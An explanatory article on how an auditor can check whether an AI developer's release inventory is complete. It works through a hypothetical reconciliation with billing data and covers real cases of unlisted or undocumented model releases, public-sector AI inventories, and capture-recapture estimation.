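Heron's developer lists 40 releases in its inventory. After combining price codes and resolving aliases, the auditor finds 45 snapshots in the billing data and can match 36 of them to the inventory.

| | Billed | Not billed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Not listed | 9 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 45 | Unknown | Unknown |

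There are 13 unmatched items, nine that the developer billed but didn't list and four that it listed but didn't bill. Comparing only the totals would show a difference of five. If the billing data had contained 40 snapshots, of which 36 matched, the totals would have been equal despite eight unmatched items.

The match rate also depends on which list the auditor starts from. An auditor who starts from the inventory finds 36 of its 40 entries in the billing data, or 90%. An auditor who starts from the billing data finds 36 of its 45 entries on the inventory, or 80%. The second figure is the relevant one for judging whether the inventory is complete.

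Neither figure is the sign-off rate. Suppose all 40 listed releases have a sign-off. If each of the nine unlisted items either has a sign-off or isn't a separate release, the rate is still 100%. If all nine are releases without a sign-off, the rate falls to 40 out of 49, or about 82%. If the four unbilled entries also never reached a user, they would drop out of the count, and the rate would be 36 out of 45, or 80%.

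The auditor can't choose between these rates until someone has explained the differences. ISACA treats a reconciliation as valid only if people research, explain and resolve its differences promptly. For each of the 13 items, the auditor should therefore keep the original entries, the developer's explanation and a document that supports it. The item stays unresolved if the developer gives an explanation but no supporting document.

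## What does an unmatched item reveal?

An unmatched item shows only that two records disagree. Nine snapshots in the billing records of Heron's developer have no match on its release list. Any of them could be listed under a different spelling, or could be a model that nobody reviewed. To tell which, the auditor has to find out why there is no match.

### Six reasons for a missing entry

| Cause | What would confirm it | What would rule it out |
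|---|---|---|
| Naming difference | Both names lead to weights files with the same hash | The hashes differ |
| Timing difference | The release is on the inventory for the year before or after | It is on neither |
| Disagreement about scope | A rule written before the audit excludes releases of this kind | The developer listed similar releases, or wrote the rule after the auditor asked |
| Clerical omission | A sign-off for the same snapshot and users, dated before first use | No sign-off from before first use |
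| Release that bypassed the process | Outside use began without a sign-off | A genuine sign-off from before first use |
| Concealment | Deleted entries, or a message telling staff to keep the release off the list | Rarely possible, though a public announcement at the time counts against it |

If the inventory contains a release under another name, this often leaves one unmatched item on each list, whereas an omission leaves only one in total. The auditor can therefore start by trying to pair the nine unlisted snapshots with the four inventory entries that have no billing. At most four of the nine can be paired, so at least five need a different explanation, such as a second name for a release that the auditor has already matched.

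Timing differences are worth investigating even when the release appears on the next year's inventory. If customers started using a snapshot on 29 December and the manager signed off on 3 January, the snapshot went out without a review.

A disagreement about scope is harder to judge because both sides may be right under their own definitions. Suppose the developer says it doesn't list previews for fewer than ten customers. If that rule was in its written policy before the audit, the explanation is plausible. But if the developer listed two such previews in spring and left out a third in autumn, the rule doesn't explain the omission. Even when a valid rule keeps a preview off the list, the preview may still need a safety review, so the auditor still has to ask for the sign-off.

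The date of the sign-off helps show whether an unlisted release was a clerical omission or bypassed review. Anyone can type a date into a form, so the auditor should take the time from the review system's log. The sign-off also has to cover everyone who was given access. For example, approval for a test with fifty partners doesn't cover a public release.

A bypass and a concealed release can leave identical records because they differ in what people knew and intended. A research team that had never heard of the sign-off rule and a manager who wanted to avoid it would both produce a model with no ticket. Edits to the inventory soon after the audit request would suggest concealment, as would staff who deny knowing about a model they helped launch.

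### Listed releases with no outside trace

An entry in the inventory with no match in the billing data may be a release that the developer cancelled, offered privately or dated wrongly.

If the developer cancelled an unmatched item before release, a message from the time should record the cancellation, and the serving logs should show no outside requests. Even an hour of customer use rules out this explanation, because a release that the developer quickly withdrew still counts as a release. An item that never reached anyone should come off the list.

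A private release might run on a partner's own machines, where the developer's meter doesn't record its use. The contract and the record of the file transfer would support that explanation, and the partner can confirm it. To check for a wrong date, the auditor searches the billing data for other periods. If the same identifier first appears in September 2025, someone probably typed the wrong year.

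The private release needs more thought than the other two because, if the developer had left it off the inventory, it would have appeared in neither record. It is worth asking for a list of partner contracts and checking it for other private releases.

### The model behind ChatGPT's routing

On 27 September 2025, ChatGPT users reported that a model they hadn't chosen was answering some of their messages. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges the next day. Technical data recorded with each exchange identified the model that had answered. In some, that model was gpt-5-chat-safety, and another field showed that an automatic switch had selected it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a changelog that mainly covers ChatGPT, doesn't mention that name in its entries for August to October.

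On 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for those topics. He added that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had already said that the company would soon route some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI was therefore probably not trying to hide the whole system. But the post didn't mention a separate safety model, and Turley's phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" covers much more than acute distress.

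Lex argues that the system reacted even to ordinary warmth. In one pair of messages, a plain request to condense a reply went to gpt-5, while the same request with praise and a pet name for the chatbot went to gpt-5-chat-safety. One pair is weak evidence of what triggered the switch, but the evidence that the identifier existed is much stronger, because it came directly from the telemetry and other users reported similar results. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reported a second unannounced name, gpt-5-a-t-mini, which seemed to handle requests for something potentially illegal.

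The most likely explanation for the gap in the release notes is that OpenAI regarded gpt-5-chat-safety as part of GPT-5 or of the router rather than as a separate launch. An auditor with access to the weights could test this by comparing hashes. A list of snapshots would need only one entry if the two names ran the same weights with different instructions, but a second if the weights differed.

Nothing public shows that OpenAI skipped an internal review of this model, but its later publications don't show that it carried one out. The 3 October release notes say that the router had been sending sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models and would now send many of them to an updated GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) refers only to "safer models". According to the summary of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025),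 the safety results published that month compare the default model's August and October versions.

In its release notes for 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back an o4-mini snapshot deployed less than a week earlier, because its monitoring had detected more content flags. No previous entry mentions the snapshot, so customers might never have read about it if it had worked well.

In early 2026, OpenAI restored a thinking level in GPT-5.2 that it had reduced by mistake in January. A list of planned launches would not include an accidental change like this. If the agreed definition covers such changes, the auditor needs a history of the settings that were in force.

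### Meta's variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, ranks models by showing visitors two anonymous answers and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks.

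The researchers found them by collecting 5,864 of these contests between January and March 2025. They asked the models who they were, then asked a question so easy that both answers would tie, to avoid disturbing the rankings. A model labelled kronus identified itself as Meta's Llama 73 times. For two others, unicorn-engine-4 and unicorn-engine-7, the attribution is based on one reply each. Another 14 labels, including kiwi and pegasus, remained unattributed.

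A model's answer about who trained it is weak evidence. Some of the leaderboard's own experimental routers produced answers naming OpenAI or Google, and Singh and colleagues had to correct for that. Because Llama's weights are public, answers from another company's modified copy could also name Meta. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard. Still, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, a point-by-point reply from the site's operator, doesn't dispute their count of Meta variants.

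LMArena denies that the tests were secret or unfair. It says that it published its policy on unreleased models on 1 March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that larger companies submit more because they build more. The two sides also disagree about how far a developer can raise its score by testing many variants and publishing the best, but that question matters for the rankings, not for a release inventory.

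In its reply, LMArena says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, whereas the table by Singh and colleagues lists six. This is only a rough check on the researchers' method, because the two counts cover different periods, and it doesn't prove that they missed three models. But asking a sample of models who they are can easily miss one that rarely appears, and the researchers call their own count very conservative.

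The operator's records would be a much better source for an auditor. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena gives each unreleased model a unique anonymous label and shares the results privately with the developer, so it must know which developer is behind each label. The developer's safety team can't alter the operator's records, and testing a model creates an entry whether or not anyone reviewed the model.

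Meta also had a listing that an auditor could easily match to the wrong model. The leaderboard included Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta had customised to please human voters, and not the Maverick model that anyone could download. On 8 April 2025, the leaderboard's operator said that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta replied that this was a chat-optimised version and that the company experiments with many variants, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

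A matching rule that ignored the end of a model's name would have treated the two Mavericks as the same model and hidden one of them. Arena now requires a developer that wants an early public score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and an auditor can ask for that letter.

### Models under invented names

On 11 March 2026, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. The listing named no developer. Some people suspected it was DeepSeek's next model, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. On 18 March, Xiaomi's AI team said it was an "early internal test build" of its own MiMo-V2-Pro, RTHK (2026) reported.

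OpenRouter's listing showed that Hunter Alpha existed, but only Xiaomi's statement showed whose model it was. Matching names would not have connected it to an inventory of Xiaomi models. OpenRouter presumably knew who the developer was, since it had to send requests to the model. An auditor should therefore ask the developer for every code name it has used with outside platforms, and ask the platforms to confirm the list.

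Xiaomi's use of the word "internal" could also mislead an auditor. A developer might reasonably leave internal test builds off its inventory, but customers of a public service could use Hunter Alpha. Treating Hunter Alpha as another name for MiMo-V2-Pro would be unsafe too. An early build probably had different weights, so a sign-off for the finished model wouldn't cover it.

Other developers have done the same. OpenRouter's *Pony Alpha* (2026) gives a release date of 6 February 2026 and now carries a note that the model was an early testing version of GLM-5. In August, OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) said that the model's provider had chosen to remain anonymous during the preview. Constantin's *A free AI model is winning over developers* (2026) described it as popular with programmers, although nobody knew whose servers it ran on. It is not obvious which developer's inventory should include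 an anonymous listing like this, or one of the 14 unattributed labels on the leaderboard, but the auditor of any developer that might have built the model can ask that developer whether it did.

### An unauthorised change to Grok

In mid-May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's explanation in full. According to xAI, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each request, at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May. The change bypassed the company's review process for prompts, it said. xAI reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

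Users exposed this change by reading Grok's replies, without any list or log. Odd behaviour can give an auditor a lead, but it rarely shows what changed, and a subtler edit might have gone unnoticed. The prompt's version history is a better record, which the auditor can compare with the approvals. The auditor should also compare the latest approved version with the prompt that is running, because someone who bypasses the review may bypass the version history too.

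xAI promised extra checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, a monitoring team on duty at all hours, and public copies of Grok's prompts. The extra checks address the cause, while the monitoring team can only shorten the next incident. The public copies give outsiders something to compare, but xAI decides what to upload. As VentureBeat points out, the company didn't explain how the change had got through.

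xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February as well, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). If both explanations are right, either the company hadn't closed the first gap by May or it had more than one. An auditor who found the May change would want to see what xAI had fixed in February and whether anyone had tested the fix.

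### Did these count as releases?

The answer depends on the definition, as it did for Heron's first five events.

| Case | New weights on offer | New group of users | Existing users got something different | Control it may have missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-chat-safety | Unclear | No | Yes | None known |
| Meta's leaderboard variants | Probably | Yes | No | Review before outside use, if Meta required one for tests |
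| Hunter Alpha | Probably | Yes | No | Review before outside use, if Xiaomi required one for test builds |
| Grok's prompt | No | No | Yes | Prompt review, as xAI confirmed |

If only new weights count as a release, the Grok change doesn't qualify, although it is the only one of the four cases in which the developer has admitted that a control failed. An auditor using that definition would need to test prompt changes separately.

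Arena treats a model as unreleased if its weights aren't open and no public API or service offers it. Under that definition, Meta's private variants were unreleased, even though members of the public read their answers. California's SB 53 wasn't yet in force, but its exclusion for access mainly for development or evaluation would probably have covered the variants too.

That exclusion fits the anonymous OpenRouter models less well. OpenRouter says Pony Alpha's provider logged all prompts and might use them to improve the model, which sounds like evaluation. But OpenRouter also recommends the model for "real-world use" on the same page, and its page for Ox Alpha mentions "production workloads". A developer that advertises a model for production work will struggle to argue that it was mainly running a test.

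### Following up the unmatched items

Suppose the auditor of Heron's developer has now traced all 13 unmatched items.

| Finding | Billed but not listed | Listed but not billed | Effect on the 40 listed releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming difference | 2 | 2 | None, because they pair off |
| Timing difference, with a sign-off before first use | 1 | 0 | Adds 1 |
| Outside the agreed scope: a filter model and a snapshot only staff used | 2 | 0 | None |
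| Clerical omission, with a sign-off before first use | 2 | 0 | Adds 2 |
| Bypass, with no sign-off | 2 | 0 | Adds 2 |
| Cancelled before anyone used it | 0 | 1 | Removes 1 |
| Private release on a partner's machines | 0 | 1 | None |

The auditor adds each omitted release to the population. That makes 44 releases, of which 42 had a sign-off, or about 95%. The developer may improve safety by reviewing the other two after the auditor asks about them, but the rate for the year stays the same.

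The next step is to find out why the two releases bypassed the process. The people who launched them usually know more than the people who keep the inventory. The auditor traces one of the two, heron-chem-preview, back from its first customer request and learns that the partnerships team ran it on the team's own servers. The deployment system's block on unlisted snapshots doesn't cover those servers.

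The auditor uses the cause of the mismatch to decide where to look for more omissions. If the cause was a naming difference, the auditor only needs to correct the matching rule and rerun it on everything. If it was a clerical omission, the auditor might check the same person's other launches. Here, the auditor asks for every weights file that the partnerships team's servers loaded during the year, and finds two more previews. Neither is in the billing data, because the partners paid nothing.

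All 39 genuine releases on the original inventory had a sign-off, but four of the seven missing from it did not. The sign-off rate across all 46 known releases is therefore 91% (42 of 46).

#### Can the auditor still use the inventory?

If the only problems are naming differences and a few clerical slips, the auditor can correct the list and carry on. If a release bypassed the normal process, correcting the list isn't enough, because other releases may have bypassed it the same way. The auditor could instead build the population of releases from the servers' records, and use the developer's list only to find out what the developer knew about each one. If there are signs of concealment, the auditor should stop relying on any record that the people involved could edit, and take the matter to someone senior to them, such as the board.

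The developer will probably offer a corrected inventory, which will match the billing data because the developer copied the missing names from the auditor's findings. To test the new list, the auditor needs a record that wasn't used to make the correction, such as a reseller's statement. The auditor should also keep the original inventory and report what was missing from it. Otherwise, a reader of the final report might think the developer knew about all 46 releases from the start.

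If the auditor can't establish how many routes to customers exist, they can't use the inventory to draw a conclusion about every release. They could still report on the releases that went through the main deployment system, as long as they state that limit.

### Why one bypass can outweigh ten naming errors

Suppose an auditor finds ten naming errors at one developer and one model that bypassed review at another. Correcting the names at the first developer changes neither the size of the population nor the sign-off rate. The errors took some time to fix, but every model there had been reviewed.

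The second auditor has found both a model that reached people without a review and a way for others to do the same. In a year with 50 releases, one unsigned release lowers the sign-off rate by only two percentage points, but that figure doesn't reflect what the model could do or how many others could have been released that way. Similarly, under the PCAOB's AS 2201, the severity of a weakness in financial controls depends on the errors it could reasonably let through and how large they might be, not on whether one has already occurred.

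For a model release, it seems sensible to consider what the model can do, who could use it, how long they had access, and whether the access route is still open. A small translation model that ten partners used for a day is a minor case. If heron-chem-preview had weaker chemistry filters and stayed available for three months, that would be a serious case, even with fewer users. The Grok change involved no new model, but it affected replies across a large social network.

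Naming errors aren't always harmless either. If the developer can't say which weights were behind ten of its own product names, the auditor can't confirm that the reviewed snapshots were the ones customers used. One of the ten might be a different model, as the experimental Maverick was. The auditor can treat an error as only a naming error after matching the hashes or finding equally good evidence, but not before.

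When time is short, it is better to start with the item that would be worst if nobody had reviewed it, which for Heron's developer is the chemistry preview. Naming differences are the easiest items to clear, but an auditor could spend a week on them, reducing the list from nine to five, without learning anything about safety.

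## How complete were AI inventories when outsiders checked them?

The best-documented outside checks of AI inventories cover US federal agencies, which must publish lists of how they use AI. AI developers don't publish their internal release inventories, so researchers and journalists have instead checked whether developers published safety documents for the models they released.

### Agencies that published nothing

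An executive order of December 2020 required most civilian agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and later guidance set a deadline of March 2022. In autumn 2022, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, looked for the inventories of 220 agencies. They tried the web address that the guidance recommended, each agency's own site, a central government site and ordinary web searches. They found no inventory for 168 of the agencies (76%). They released their findings in December 2022.

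The 76% isn't a rate of omission, because an agency that used no AI had nothing to list, and the order didn't say whether such an agency had to publish a statement anyway. To find agencies that had failed to list something, the researchers needed evidence of AI use from outside the inventories.

They used a 2020 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work. A research team that included Ho had canvassed 142 major departments and agencies and identified those using or experimenting with machine learning. The report does well on the three questions for judging a record, because researchers wrote it, each entry came from their own search, and the agencies couldn't edit it. It also came out before the order, so nobody could have copied it from the inventories.

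| Agencies checked | Number | No published inventory |
|---|---|---|
| All, with sub-agencies counted separately | 220 | 168 (76%) |
| Those with more than 400 employees | 125 | 78 (62%) |
| Those known to use AI | 49 | 23 (47%) |
| Large agencies known to use AI, with sub-agencies counted under their parent | 23 | 11 (48%) |

The last row follows the paper's table, but according to the paper's text, only 11 of the 23 large agencies known to use AI had published an inventory, which would leave 12 (52%) without one. By either count, about half had published none.

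The ACUS report was about three years old by then, and some agencies may have stopped using the AI it described. But it covered only machine learning, which is narrower than the order's definition of AI, and agencies had probably adopted more AI since. More than 49 agencies therefore probably had something to list.

### Uses missing from published inventories

Those rates are for whole inventories. Lawrence and colleagues give examples of individual uses that were missing from inventories, but no rate. One example is the Traveler Verification Service, which Customs and Border Protection uses to compare travellers' faces with stored photos. The inventory of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, omitted this service but included some of the agency's other AI uses. Concealment seems unlikely, because the agency had a public website about the technology and had published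 six privacy assessments of the border checks that use it.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development published a statement that it had no relevant AI uses, although the ACUS report had identified at least one. The researchers counted the department as compliant when they checked only whether it had published something, and as noncompliant when they compared its statement with the ACUS report.

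The Department of Energy listed 45 uses, all from three of its offices. Its fossil energy office had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020 but listed none. This looks like a large omission, though some of those projects may have fallen under the order's exemption for AI research and development. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration evidently read the order as covering more, since it listed 36 uses connected with scientific research.

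### Missing fields are a different problem

A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 20 of them listed about 1,200 current and planned AI uses, about 200 of them in operation. The other three reported none. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories.

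GAO's 75% is close to the Stanford researchers' 76%, but the two figures measure different things. GAO's examples of incomplete data are mostly blank fields, such as an entry that didn't give the project's stage of development. Two agencies had also listed items that they later decided were not AI, which is an accuracy problem. GAO checked the inventories against the reporting rules, and that check wouldn't normally reveal a use that an agency had left out entirely.

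An auditor should also treat incomplete entries and omitted releases as separate problems. A developer can easily fill in a missing date, but the inventory may still omit releases even when every field is filled in.

GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes Customs and Border Protection, sent GAO a newer inventory in March 2024, but GAO concluded that gaps remained.

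### Federal inventories since then

*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 of 35 large agencies (86%) had published the AI compliance plans the White House requires, compared with 12% for an earlier kind of plan in 2022. The paper didn't measure whether the agencies' AI inventories were complete.

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The think tank Brookings counts 41 agencies with uses in the 2025 inventory, compared with 21 in 2023. The inventories may have grown because agencies use more AI or because they leave less of it out, and these totals don't show how much each contributed.

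Some gaps are deliberate and disclosed. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the Department of Justice listed 315 entries for 2025 and said its inventory was incomplete because legal restrictions prevented it from sharing some information.

Three rules in the current instructions to agencies would suit a release inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office, tells agencies to include a use when they are unsure, to report a retired use once more in the following year, and never to reuse an identifier. The last two rules let an auditor compare consecutive inventories and ask about any identifier that disappears without a retirement entry.

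GAO's 2026 review *AI in Small Business Contracting* describes an omission that lasted for years. The Small Business Administration adopted a machine learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes, but believed it had no AI uses to report for 2021 to 2023. Officials told GAO that they had missed the tool because nobody had asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer.

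In 2024 the agency asked everyone and compiled an internal list of 21 uses, but never published it. Officials couldn't explain why, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented the decisions. The agency published its first inventory, with seven uses, in March 2026, and accepted GAO's recommendation to write inventory procedures.

Senator Joni Ernst had noticed the gap much earlier. In 2024, according to ExecutiveGov, she asked the agency why it hadn't reported uses that it had acknowledged in public. She was testing the inventory for completeness by comparing it with the agency's own public statements.

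### The same test for AI developers

Nobody can use the agencies' 47% to estimate how many releases a developer omits, because agencies list their uses of AI and developers list the models they release. An auditor can still test a developer's list the same way, by starting from a list that someone else made for another purpose.

Researchers have run this kind of check on developers' published documents instead of an inventory. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) took 14 image and video generators from public leaderboards and looked for a model card or system card for each. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma were among those with neither. The paper cautions that a developer may have safeguards it hasn't documented, so the lack of a card doesn't prove that no review took place.

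*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reported a much better result from a much larger check. Of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 498 had some kind of card, but only 376 had any fields about safety. Under GAO's distinction, two documents were missing and 122 lacked a section.

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 30 AI agents surveyed in the AI Agent Index had their own system card. Some of the other 26 may run on a model that has a card, but that card wouldn't cover the tools and memory the agent adds.

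### Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1

In spring 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. It published a model card and a technical report for Gemini 2.5 only after a significant delay, which led British lawmakers to question whether Google had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford Report (2025). The same article criticises Meta for publishing no technical report on Llama 4, released that same spring. Meta did publish a model card with safety results for Llama 4, so whether a researcher counts that release as documented depends on which document they look for.

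OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, also without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and wouldn't get a separate card, in a statement that AllSides (2025) partly reproduced. When OpenAI later added the model to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported some safety results for it, including a score of 0.23 on one test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. OpenAI still maintained that it was not a frontier model. The company also opened a web page for its safety test results and promised to publish them more often, according to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, a summary of TechCrunch's report.

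OpenAI's argument had some basis in what companies had promised. Several had committed to publish reports for major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, so a model that isn't the most powerful available arguably falls outside that promise. Fortune (2025) noted the commitment when xAI released Grok 4 without a report in July 2025. The same argument is harder to make for Grok 4, which Fortune calls xAI's latest frontier model.

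California's SB 53 has since made a report compulsory for new and substantially modified frontier models, but developers still judge which modifications are substantial. Within weeks of the law taking effect, a dispute over that kind of judgment arose under Google's own safety framework, which calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, and it scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

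The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google whether it had published any evaluations for the Deep Think update. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, infers that the updated Deep Think had run on the new model from the start. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. A model can also score higher with the same weights if it uses more computation on each question, and only Google can compare the weights files.

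The number of missing cards among these three releases depends on the rule.

| Rule | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Updated Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own card on launch day | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Its own card, however late | Present | Missing | Missing, unless it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Any published safety results, including those for the model it ran on | Present | Present | Present, if Google correctly identified the model or published a card for it a week later |

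A researcher could report anywhere from zero to three missing cards without getting any fact wrong. The first rule also works only if someone checks on launch day or saves a dated copy, because a year later a late card looks the same as one published on time.

### One document for several models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 summaries and judged that 20 models lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

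The 39 summaries and the 20 models without one don't show that about a third of models had no summary, because a summary can cover more than one model. Google published single summaries for whole families of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones for models in the same family, so the 39 summaries could cover well over 39 models.

OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL accepts that OpenAI may not need a separate summary for Sol if it built Sol from Luna, unless the two differ enough to count as separate models. AIAL intends to treat such pairs as separate in future, which could raise its count of missing summaries even if no developer changes what it publishes.

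Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them only by accident. In a study like this, "missing" means "not found", and a developer can correct the count by supplying a link.

### Can outsiders match a card to the model in use?

A model can have a card that doesn't name the exact snapshot the developer tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer models through an API. Seven published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named a fixed snapshot that customers could call, and some of its results still came from other internal versions. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 refers to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't connect these names, so an outsider can confirm that GPT-5 has a card but can't tell which snapshot the card describes.

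Eight of the nine companies kept a changelog. Abraham and Bucknall propose measuring the "coverage gap", the share of released versions with no changelog entry, but haven't yet done so because it would take long and continuous monitoring. The earlier trace of 20 OpenAI snapshots, which found two gaps, measured the same thing on a small scale.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) made a similar measurement for safety policies by comparing successive versions of developers' safety frameworks with the developers' accounts of what they had changed. Those accounts did not specifically identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. An AI system did the first round of coding and Zhu, who designed the coding rules, settled the doubtful cases, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

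Developers did not identify 70% of the policy changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. These rates apply to policy changes, not releases, but the difference should concern an auditor, because release lists with the same tendency would omit unfavorable entries more often than favorable ones.

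## Can the records show how many releases they all miss?

In a first comparison of the inventory with the billing data, the auditor of Heron's developer found 36 releases in both, four only in the inventory and nine only in the billing data. The auditor had no figure for releases missing from both. Capture-recapture can estimate that number from how much the two records overlap.

Ecologists use the method to count animals. They catch a batch of fish from a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. *Capture–recapture sampling and indirect sampling* traces the arithmetic to 1786, when Laplace used it to estimate the population of France from its births. US officials applied it to the 1950 census to estimate coverage errors, according to *Generating contingency tables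 with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023), and epidemiologists use it to test how complete a disease register is.

### From overlap to an estimate

Let the inventory hold n1 releases and the billing data n2, with m releases in both. If the developer made N releases in all, the inventory holds n1/N of them. Provided that listed releases are no more likely to be billed than unlisted ones, the inventory should hold the same share of the billed releases, which is m/n2. Setting the two shares equal gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

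N = n1 × n2 / m

For Heron's developer, the estimated total is 40 × 45 / 36 = 50 releases. The two records together contain 49 different releases, so an estimated one is missing from both. Multiplying the four releases that were only listed by the nine that were only billed, then dividing by the 36 matches, gives the missing number more quickly.

With small numbers the formula tends to run slightly high, and it gives no answer at all if nothing matches. Chapman's version corrects for both:

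N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here it gives 49.97, so the correction hardly matters.

Chance matters more, because an overlap of 36 or more would still occur about 4% of the time if the developer had made 54 releases. For 55 releases, the figure falls to 1.8%. With the usual cut-off of 2.5% at each end, the 95% range for the total is 49 to 54, so zero to five releases could be missing from both records. A common shortcut formula gives 48 to 52, which starts below the number of releases the auditor has already seen. An auditor who reports the estimate of one missing release should also report the range.

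### What has to be true

The range reflects only chance variation and assumes that the method suits the data. *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (2020) lists five assumptions of the method. The population must stay the same between the two lists, and the lists must be independent. Every item must have an equal chance of appearing on at least one list. Neither list may contain duplicates or items that don't belong, and the matching must be perfect.

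The table shows what happens to Heron's estimate when an assumption fails.

| Problem | Calculation | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 × 45 / 36 | 50 | 50 |
| Auditor misses four genuine matches | 40 × 45 / 32 | 56 | 50 |
| Auditor makes two false matches | 40 × 45 / 38 | 47 | 50 |
| Billing data runs into the next year and includes five later releases | 40 × 50 / 36 | 56 | 50 |
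| Small previews are less likely than major launches to be in either record | 40 × 40 / 36.5 | 44 | 50 |
| One launch form feeds both records | 40 × 45 / 36 | 50 | 60 |
| Ten more releases bypass both records | 40 × 45 / 36 | 50 | 60 |

An auditor who misses a match counts one release as two, and the smaller overlap makes the records look less complete than they are. With four missed matches, the estimated number of releases missing from both rises from one to about three. Careful matching and a firm cut-off rule can fix these errors, so the auditor should follow up every unmatched item before calculating anything.

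Unequal chances are harder to fix. In the row on previews, 40 of the 50 releases are major launches, each with a 95% chance of being in each record, and the other ten are previews with a 20% chance. Nearly all of the overlap then comes from major launches, which makes both records look more complete than they are. *Generating contingency tables* suggests dividing a population into groups, such as by age or sex, so that the assumptions need to hold only within each group. The auditor could separate previews from major launches, but each record would hold only about two previews. In about two years out of three, no preview would be in both, and the basic formula would divide by zero.

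### Records with a common source

The last two rows of the table have the same counts as the first, although their true total is 60 instead of 50. If there were 60 releases and the records were independent, the auditor would expect 30 matches. A launch form that creates an entry in both records could raise that to 36, and the estimate would fall to 50. If ten releases had no chance of entering either record, the estimate could be right about the other 50 and still miss those ten. No further calculation on the two lists would distinguish these cases.

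Disease registers have the same weakness. *Legionnaires' disease* tested the reporting of cases in Belgium in 2012 against a second list, which came from microbiologists who were also required to report to the register. According to the paper, this may have made the register look more complete than it was.

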